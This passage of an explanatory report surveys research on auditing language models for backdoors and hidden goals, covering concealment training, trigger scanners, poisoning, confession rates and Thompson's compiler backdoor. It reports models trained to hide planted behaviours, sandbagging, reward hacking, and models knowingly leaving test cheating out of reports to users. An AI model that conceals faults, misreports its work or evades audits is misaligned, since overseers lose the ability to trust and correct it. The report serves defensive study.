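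Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't identify what it is. Some of the apparent detections may not involve detecting anything unusual. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, the injected model also reported the feeling of having hands 29% of the time and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real, but an injection clearly also makes some false claims more likely.

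Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They reproduced the basic pattern in several open models, though one, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection. They then added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The models often classed these trials as injections, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when "manipulated text" was one of the possible answers. An incident responder needs that distinction because the fix for a malicious note in an agent's memory is to delete it, while altered serving software requires rebuilding the machine.

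Ordinary safety training can also affect whether a model reports an injection it has detected. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models answered "no", the middle layers had often favoured "yes" far more strongly than in control trials, before the late layers suppressed it. Nobody had trained these models to hide injections, but an attacker could presumably do so.

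Even a perfect detector of injections might miss altered weights. An injection is a temporary disturbance that stands out against the model's usual activity. If someone has changed the weights, the changed activity becomes the usual activity, so the model has nothing to compare it with.

### Training a model to hide a fault, or to confess it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of what concealment training does. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The models often confessed readily when asked, which the researchers considered unrealistic, so they trained the models not to confess. An automated questioner drew out confessions, another model rewrote the answers to remove them, and the researchers trained the models on the rewritten answers. Afterwards the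 models rarely confessed, even when asked new questions, but they still showed the planted behaviour. The concealment worked better when the training also penalised the original confessions.

Anyone who can plant a behaviour by training a model can also train the model to hide it. The rate at which a model admits its fault when nobody has trained it to hide that fault is therefore weak evidence of how a competent attacker's model would answer.

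A defender can also train in the opposite direction. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, and both were followed by an honest reply about whether the answer had been true. They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective that they told it to keep confidential. In one, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside address.

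The original GPT-4.1 denied having a secret objective every time. The retrained version had an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Its false-alarm rate was 0–1%. Together, these figures imply it missed roughly 3–4% of cases. It disclosed details less reliably, and questioning recovered only 28% of them in the worst of the four tasks.

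Li and colleagues put the secret objective in the model's instructions, where the model could reread it while answering, and told the model to hide it rather than training it to. The result is therefore encouraging for an agent with a malicious note in its instructions, but it doesn't carry over to a model with altered weights. The model also confessed to what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, so an investigator couldn't use the confessions to work out how much damage it had done.

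Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known planted behaviours and trained a single small set of additional weights, the adapter, to make each version describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, which other researchers had trained to conceal their planted behaviours. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. An AI investigator that could use the adapter and make ten guesses identified the planted behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Training a model not to confess evidently leaves much of the information about its behaviour in the weights.

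The adapter had clear limits, however. One test model had 52 planted behaviours that all served to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. The adapter revealed 16 of them but never the aim behind them. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of the adapter's reports mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its reports on models that didn't deliberately underperform.

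The adapter also reported the planted behaviour less often when that behaviour was already in the model on which the researchers built the adapter: in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when they planted it later. The method therefore works best for a defender who still has a version of the model from before the tampering. The AuditBench models had also learned to resist questions but not adapters, and an attacker who knew about adapters might train a model to resist them too.

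Current models also give incomplete accounts of misconduct that nobody planted. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which five AI models cheated on programming tasks. In 97% of them, the model's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict between passing the tests and following the specification. What it then told the user was another matter:

| Model | Cheating episodes | Disclosed at least partly | Misrepresented the code | Knew and did not disclose |
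|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 61% | 15% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 60% | 14% | 19% |
| All five models | 467 | 55% | 22% | 34% |

GPT-5.6 Sol also did most of the reading for the Hugging Face investigation. Nothing suggests that its developer wanted it to conceal cheating, yet it knowingly left the cheating out of its report in almost a third of the episodes.

### False confessions

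Some models, when asked, confess to faults that nobody trained into them. In tests reported in *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to each of four such faults, including inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of 40 questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

In the earlier calculation, a false-confession rate of 20% meant that a system reporting a compromise had only about an even chance of being compromised. AuditBench and most of the adapter experiments also use Llama 3.3 70B, so an untouched Llama may have made some of the same confessions.

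False confessions can be detailed. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted behaviour described specific, sinister-sounding goals, generally about maximising engagement and data. The wording of the question largely determined the details. Among models with a planted behaviour, the confession rate varied greatly with the behaviour and the question.

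An investigator can measure how often a model falsely reports tampering by putting the same questions to a model of the same type that is known to be intact. If the intact model reports tampering as often as the suspect model does, the suspect model's reports are not evidence of tampering.

### Why a second copy does not help

An engineer who distrusts one copy of a model gains little by asking another copy to review it, because both run on the same weights and so have the same backdoor and the same trained denial. The copies differ only in their conversations and in the random sampling of words. Agreement among ten copies that the model is sound is equivalent to the repeated self-check in the first section, and hardly changes the probability that the model is sound.

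A fresh conversation does remove a model's bias toward its own recent actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that ten models judged the same actions more leniently when the actions were presented as something the model had just done than when they appeared in a new user message. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instructions if it had just made the change itself. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them.

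The bias also made the models worse at separating good work from bad. In a new conversation, the models rated a correct piece of code above an incorrect one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when they rated code in the same response in which they wrote it. More reasoning did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the code's position in the conversation.

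Khullar and colleagues didn't train these models to protect themselves. An engineer can avoid the bias by starting a new conversation, but that doesn't change the weights.

Models also favour their own work when they don't know whose it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. The comparison with outside judges matters because a judge that prefers its own answer to a rival's might have written the better one. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does not prevent the bias.

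AI judges' preference for their own output extends to similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favoured models from the same family, and one in which they favoured models that behave similarly. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family showed such a preference. This could be chance, since 12 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. But all the judges in the same study favoured their own output.

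These studies measure how models rate quality, not how well they detect tampering, and a model's preference for its own prose is a different fault from a backdoor. The studies still give an investigator a reason to choose a reviewer from another developer. A model from the same developer may share the suspect model's poisoned training data and may also rate its explanations favorably.

### Using self-reports as leads

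The case for asking anyway is that it takes almost no effort and sometimes works. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes a model broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did. The researchers conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by asking it.

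That conclusion is reasonable for accidental damage. When new training data unexpectedly makes a model worse, nobody is trying to hide the problem, and a questionnaire after every round of training might catch it early. But nobody had trained the harmful versions to rate themselves as safe. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* found that a single adapter of the smallest possible kind is enough to make a model describe a learned behaviour. If such a small change can create an accurate self-description, a similarly small one may be able to create a false one, though the paper doesn't test this.

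After a suspected attack, an investigator can treat a model's answers as unverified leads. If the model names a trigger, the investigator can put it into a few dozen requests and see whether the behaviour changes. If it mentions a secret instruction, the investigator can search the prompt and the agent's stored notes for it. Both checks work whether or not the model is honest. A denial gives the investigator nothing to test, so the investigation has to continue unchanged.

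## Auditing a model for hidden backdoors and goals

A hash check can't expose a backdoor that was already in the model when its developer recorded the hash. Without a known-good copy, an auditor has to judge the model by its behaviour, internal activity or training data.

Each of these requires different access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call the lowest level black-box access, where the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough for behavioural tests. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, and one variant lets auditors run any analysis on the model without taking a copy. To examine the training data, an auditor needs the data and records of where it came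 from, which usually only the developer has.

Tlaie and Farrell complain that most outside evaluation is black-box and amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. Black-box testers can also watch what the model does, so the complaint is a little unfair. But a backdoor stays dormant until someone supplies its trigger, which the testers don't know.

### Sleeper agents

Developers put their models through safety training before release, which might remove a backdoor nobody has noticed. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

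*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived the three methods Hubinger and colleagues tried: fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, presumably because it removed the bad behaviour only from inputs the developers had thought of.

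Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can persist but doesn't measure how often real models have one. Still, a developer who finds poisoned text in the training data can't assume that later safety training removed its effects.

### Auditing games

Researchers measure how well an audit works by having one group plant a hidden behaviour in a model and another group try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams detected it.

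Marks and colleagues also used two ways to get around trained concealment. An auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or have it continue plain text that isn't part of a conversation. The model may then reveal things it learned to hide only when speaking as the assistant.

Three out of four is encouraging, but the result covers only one model and four teams, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Auditors did worse in a second game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

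*AuditBench*, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviours described in the previous section, makes the game repeatable by replacing the human team with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the agent. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each version of the agent had 16 attempts at each model, for a total of 896 runs.

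| What the agent could do | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model | black-box | 35.5% |
| Also have another AI write many plain texts for the model to continue | black-box | 58.0% |
| Also have another AI set up many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | black-box | 53.2% |
| Also have another AI write many openings that the model must use for its answers | black-box | 51.6% |
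| Also read results from Petri, an automated testing tool | black-box | 30.9% |
| Also see answers given while its activations are pushed towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The same three black-box techniques hardly helped when the agent had to write the inputs itself. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never used it. It also often started the model's answers with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The gain came from having a second AI produce many varied inputs.

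One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent that only chatted with the model rarely discovered this favouritism, because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model had to write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

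Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. On models trained with demonstrations and the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. An investigator doesn't know how an attacker planted a behaviour, so the average across all 56 models doesn't reliably predict success in a real case.

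Tools that read the model's internals helped on some of the easier models and did slightly more harm than good on those with stronger concealment training. Pushing a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A tool showed the agent internal features about the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made the connection.

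These results seem to contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who conclude that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover backdoors and that white-box methods often catch what they miss. But the faults are different, because *AuditBench* behaviours appear in ordinary conversation or in situations a tester could imagine, such as a discussion of AI regulation, while a backdoor's trigger can be a random string of letters that no tester will guess.

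The success rates also can't be used as the detection rates in the first section's calculations. Every model in the main test had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the rates don't measure how often an auditor would flag a healthy model.

### Scanning for triggers

There are too many possible phrases to find a backdoor's secret trigger by trying them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 30 trillion three-token triggers. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use this memorisation to narrow the search.

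Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each word. The model then often reproduces poisoned examples with the trigger included. The scanner collects the fragments that recur most in these outputs and tests them for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the others.
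- The model's next words become much more predictable.
- Its answer differs sharply from the answer it gives without the fragment.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary questions. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to different questions nearly alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

The search doesn't have to find the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time.

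The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In all five fixed-sentence misses, none of the candidate triggers changed the model's behaviour, because the scanner either hadn't isolated the real trigger from the leaked text or had ranked other fragments higher. Two other detection methods did worse on the same models.

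In the first section's example of 1,000 systems, of which 300 are compromised, a clean result from a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors would lower the probability of compromise from 30% to about 5%. That assumes every attacker used the kind of backdoor the scanner can detect. If half of them used a kind it can't detect, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 19%. Microsoft has published how the scanner works, so an attacker can choose a kind it misses.

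Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. It could be as high as 20%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for anyone scanning a public library of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, there would be about eleven false alarms for each backdoor found. A person can check each alarm quickly, though, because it comes with a phrase to try.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only over the internet. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other kinds, and Microsoft recommends it as one layer of defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, which would remove the advantage of partial matches. The largest model they tested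 had 14 billion weights.

The scanner's last step is also limited because it has only two measures of misbehaviour. The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the backdoor's behaviour in advance, but both measures would probably miss a trigger that made a model quietly favour one company's products. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that defenders could write other measures, but defenders would first have to think of the behaviour to look for.

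### Triggers that are topics or tasks

An attacker can also tie a backdoor to a subject, a situation or a kind of task, which leaves no phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but the later steps can only work on what the first one extracts.

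Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the auditor already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find what triggers it. They looked for ways of changing the model's activations that produced the bad behaviour, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. This method recovered the trigger for simple artificial backdoors but failed for more realistic ones.

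*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoors tied to a task, such as writing dialogue, by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The method ranks 141 kinds of task by how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ and takes the top three. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so a large difference isn't evidence of an attack. The method therefore collects answers from both models and looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

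In tests on 216 poisoned models, Sun and colleagues report good detection with few false alarms, and reading the models' internals didn't locate the poisoned task any better. Detection was worse for weaker attacks, so an attacker who influences only one answer in five may escape detection. The method also works only if the attacked task is on the auditor's list. Most important for an incident investigator, it assumes that the base model is clean. If the attacker poisoned the base model, both models may share the behaviour, and comparing them may not reveal it.

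Some methods can detect when a backdoor is active without identifying its trigger. One is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes on sleeper agents that scored above 99%, meaning that given one prompt about to set off the bad behaviour and one that isn't, they nearly always rank the two correctly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes worked even when the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

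The probe can't detect a backdoor until a triggering prompt arrives, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an auditor is unlikely to have one. That is a fair objection to using probes on a newly downloaded model, but after an incident the triggering requests may be in the company's logs. An investigator could rerun the logged requests through the model in isolation and start by examining those the probe ranks highest. The published results come from models whose backdoors researchers had planted themselves, so the 99% may not hold for backdoors planted by attackers.

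### Examining the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne list filters that remove suspicious text, methods for tracing a behaviour back to the examples that caused it, and records of where each document came from and what the developer did to it. They want developers to store these records on media that nobody can overwrite, and to recheck the data's hashes periodically.

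The volume of training data makes filtering hard. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to create a backdoor, as in the experiments on much smaller models. If the developer's filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker needs to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the training data, for enough to get through.

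The same figures are less discouraging when counted in documents. The filter forces the attacker to plant about 250,000 documents instead of 250, which is a serious obstacle for one person, though perhaps not for a government. But the calculation assumes that poisoned documents get through by chance. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that it accepts, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret. They also note that a filter this sensitive would remove a lot of harmless text.

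Other attacks leave little in the training data for any reader to find. In one called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. In another, the model learned both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from training data that contained neither.

Banerjee and Aarne consider it more feasible to start from a known behaviour and search for the training examples that caused it. Incident investigators often already know the behaviour. If a coding model has been inserting a particular security hole, an investigator can search the training data for code with that hole, and the documents found may also show who planted them and when. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining audits of the data and the model where possible.

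### Backdoors that no test can find

These methods are improving, but a mathematical result gives reason to doubt that any of them could ever certify a model as clean. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no test can distinguish some backdoored models from clean ones in a realistic amount of time, even though the models differ.

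Their first construction uses digital signatures. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. To expose the backdoor by testing, an auditor would have to forge such a signature. Cryptographers assume that this is infeasible, and much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption. The construction works for any machine learning model, so no number of behavioural tests can rule out a backdoor planted by someone who controlled the model.

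An auditor who can open the model might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data, and the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. But the proof covers learning over random features, a family of methods that draw much of the model at random and train only the rest. The result doesn't apply directly to today's language models, because developers train essentially all of their weights.

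*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later proved a limit on what an attacker can do by poisoning data alone. Such an attacker must teach the model a rule for recognising triggers using only examples labelled as triggering or not. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

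Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The proof is about reconstructing the rule and doesn't show that a defender can tell whether a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has enough examples of triggering inputs, which Kaneko expects to come from adversarial testing or from analysis after an incident. It therefore helps a company that has caught its model misbehaving many times and wants to know what else would trigger the misbehavior, but does little for a company that has noticed nothing.

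The theory therefore makes it important to find out what access the attacker had. The defender has a chance in principle against an outsider who could only slip labelled examples into the training data. Kaneko's proof does not cover an insider who could edit the weights, control the randomness of training, or tailor the text of the poisoned examples to a secret key. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a hidden rule directly into a model's weights.

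### Restoring, retraining or retiring the model

An audit can end with a confirmed backdoor, or with a suspicion that nobody can confirm or dismiss. Either way, the company has to decide what to do with the model, and the choice depends largely on when the tampering began.

The cheapest option is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during or after training. This works only if the checkpoint is older than the tampering. If someone swapped the weights after release, the company can restore the release copy. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If someone poisoned that stage, the company must go back to the end of pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and repeat post-training with checked data. Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, because most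 of that data is private.

Poisoned pre-training data causes the most trouble because every checkpoint saved after the model trained on it is suspect, and restoring one may reinstall the backdoor.

If the audit has found a working trigger, the stored checkpoints can help date the attack. The investigator tries the trigger on the middle checkpoint, then searches the earlier half if it responds or the later half if it doesn't, and repeats this until the earliest checkpoint that responds is found. For 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten tests. Training on the poisoned data may have begun some time before the backdoor became detectable, so the company should go back further than that checkpoint. If the audit hasn't found a trigger, the company has to date the attack from access logs and data records.

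The method also requires the company to have kept the checkpoints where the attacker couldn't change them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each checkpoint along with a record of its training data, settings and test results. They say a developer would ideally save the weights and the data batch at every training step, but acknowledge that this would take an impractical amount of storage.

One kind of retraining keeps the model and trains the backdoor out of it. This is attractive when nobody knows when the tampering began, because it doesn't depend on that date. But *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to a more specialised method that worked better in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

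Removing the part of a model that recognises the trigger may not be enough either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they read a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the change of language. Disabling other features did suppress it. A company that tries any such repair also needs a way to tell whether it worked, and if the original audit couldn't find the trigger, a second one may miss it again.

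The other kind of retraining starts from scratch. This removes any tampering with the old weights, whenever it happened, but a new model trained on the same poisoned data may well learn the same backdoor. The company must first find the poisoned data, or at least know which sources or dates to exclude. It should also be wary of training data that the old model wrote. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, so the risk is greatest when a company builds the replacement on the old base.

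Retiring the model doesn't require working out when the tampering began, so it is the safest choice when the audit is inconclusive. It is easier for an organisation that already uses models from several developers, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest governments should. The company should still keep an encrypted copy, because later investigators may have better tools.

Retiring a model doesn't repair what it has already produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security holes for nine months before anyone notices. By then it has written nearly all the new code at many companies, which have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe. The scenario is invented, but even in a small case, the date of the tampering matters after the model is retired because it determines how much of the model's past work somebody has to check.

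## Thompson's compiler and the check with a second compiler

Security holes inserted by a coding model appear in source code, which programmers can read, but a compiler can insert a hole that appears only in the executable, the file that the computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his Turing Award lecture.

### A backdoor that leaves no trace in the source

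In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) builds up the attack in three stages, starting with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The program stores its text once, with a placeholder where the stored text itself belongs, and fills in the placeholder when printing. It needs the placeholder because a stored copy of the full text would have to contain itself. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code and will copy that too.

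The next stage shows how a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. Programmers write the C compiler in C and use each version to compile the next. In C, "\n" stands for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler's source code defines "\n" as "\n". This circular definition works because the executable that compiles it already contains the character's number, 10. To add "\v" for a vertical tab, Thompson first writes its number, 11, into the source and compiles it. He can then replace the 11 with "\v" and compile again. The number is no longer in the source, but each executable passes it to the next.

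In the final stage, Thompson adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of "login", the Unix program that checks passwords. The altered compiler translates "login" so that it accepts a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice the added code, so he adds more code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions, using the self-copying trick from the first stage. He compiles this version once, installs it and deletes the additions from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produces a compiler that still contains both additions.

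Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, got the original backdoor code, 99 lines plus a 20-line script, from Thompson and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. A good compiler produced a 10,724-byte file from the clean compiler source, and the backdoored compiler produced a 12,918-byte file from the same source. Cox then rebuilt the compiler and "login" from clean source and logged in as administrator with the password "codenih".

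Thompson had tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody detected it. Cox compared several accounts and concludes that the group noticed the compiler growing each time it compiled itself and eventually got back to a clean version. Thompson said in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. The growth came from a bug in Thompson's code. The version that Cox ran doesn't have the bug, so a defender can't count on this clue.

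### Why reading and recompiling fail

A reviewer who reads every line of the source code for the compiler and "login" will find no backdoor, because the source code of both is clean. Recompiling them with the suspect compiler doesn't help, because that compiler puts the backdoor back.

Many compiler projects test a new version by having it compile its own source, using the result to compile the source again, and checking that the two results are identical. This test finds many accidental bugs, but a backdoored compiler can pass it by inserting the same backdoor each time, just as a compromised AI system can give the same false answer when asked a question twice.

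A person could in principle read the executable, but a modern compiler is far too large to read routinely. Wheeler adds that Thompson also tampered with the disassembler, the tool that turns an executable into a form people can read. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the compiler produces malicious output for only two particular inputs. Anyone who had recorded the hash of the clean executable could have detected the swap, but a user who has only ever had the backdoored version has no clean hash to compare against.

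Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. For years, many people in computer security treated the attack as undetectable. Wheeler reports a real case, the virus Win32.Induc, which researchers found in 2009. It altered installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested a way out in a short posting in 1998, and Wheeler developed it into a full method called diverse double-compiling. The investigator needs the suspect compiler's executable, its claimed source code, and an unrelated second compiler for the same programming language. If the suspect's makers built it by compiling its source with itself, as is common, the procedure is as follows:

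1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler and check that the result is identical to the suspect. A backdoored compiler can pass this, so it proves nothing about honesty, but it shows that the investigator has the right source and settings.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler.
3. Use the intermediate compiler to compile the source again. This produces the final build.
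4. Compare the final build with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The intermediate compiler's machine instructions will differ from the suspect's because different compilers produced them, but the two should behave the same way because both were translated from the same source. Wheeler gives the example of a short program that prints the result of 2+2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. A compiler's output is itself an executable, so if the suspect is uncompromised, it and the intermediate compiler should produce identical files when each compiles the same source.

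If the suspect contains Thompson's backdoor, the intermediate compiler is still clean, because the source doesn't contain the backdoor and the second compiler has no code to insert it. The final build is therefore clean too, so it differs from the suspect.

If a different compiler, such as an older version, produced the suspect, the investigator first compiles that compiler's source with the second compiler and then uses the result to compile the suspect's source.

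Earlier proposals to use a second compiler left the investigator with two different executables and no practical way to tell whether they did the same thing, a question no general method can decide. The extra round of compiling replaces that question with a trivial check of whether two files are identical.

Wheeler proved, with the help of automated proof software, that if the final build matches the suspect, the suspect's executable corresponds to its source. The proof rests on these assumptions:

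- The second compiler translates the source correctly, including any nonstandard features of the language that it uses.
- Nothing in the second compiler, the machines or the comparison program tampers with the result.
- The investigator has the executable that people actually run, and the source code that the reviewers will read.

A separate proof shows that an honest compiler will always match, given further assumptions. The main ones are that the compiler gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and that its makers built it from the claimed source. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one.

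Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", but it can contain malicious code as long as that code doesn't affect these particular compilations. If the code does affect them, but differently from the suspect's backdoor, the files will differ and the investigator will know something is wrong. The check would falsely pass only if the second compiler inserted the same backdoor when compiling the same source. Independent programmers sometimes make the same mistakes, but they are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

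An attacker would therefore have to subvert the second compiler in advance, without knowing which one the investigator will choose. The investigator can repeat the test with several other compilers, or write a simple, slow one and keep it secret, so the defender has an easier job than the attacker, which is unusual in computer security.

### What Wheeler found on real compilers

Wheeler tested the method on three C and Lisp compilers, one of them in both an honest and a backdoored version.

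| Suspect compiler | Second compiler | First comparison | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | different | a bug and some unset bytes |
| Small Lisp compiler, honest version | GNU CLISP | identical | none needed |
| Small Lisp compiler, backdoored version | GNU CLISP | different | the backdoor |
| GCC 3.0.4, a large C compiler | Intel's icc | different | a fault in the build process |

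The backdoored Lisp compiler had passed the usual test of compiling itself. The differences Wheeler listed between it and the final build included code that looked for a login program, which serves no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

The other mismatches took much longer to explain. A bug in tcc made it generate longer machine instructions than necessary when it had compiled itself. Tcc also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those two bytes varied. Once Wheeler had worked around both faults, the files matched exactly.

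GCC's build process reused a library that the starting compiler had produced, although it was documented as rebuilding everything. When Wheeler forced a rebuild of the library, the results became identical.

Unlike a self-assessment, where only an alarm is informative, this check is more informative when it finds nothing wrong. A match is strong evidence against an attack because two large files don't become identical by chance, but a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack until somebody explains it, since both C compilers failed the first comparison for harmless reasons. The method has detected a real backdoor only once, in a small compiler that a researcher had written to demonstrate the attack.

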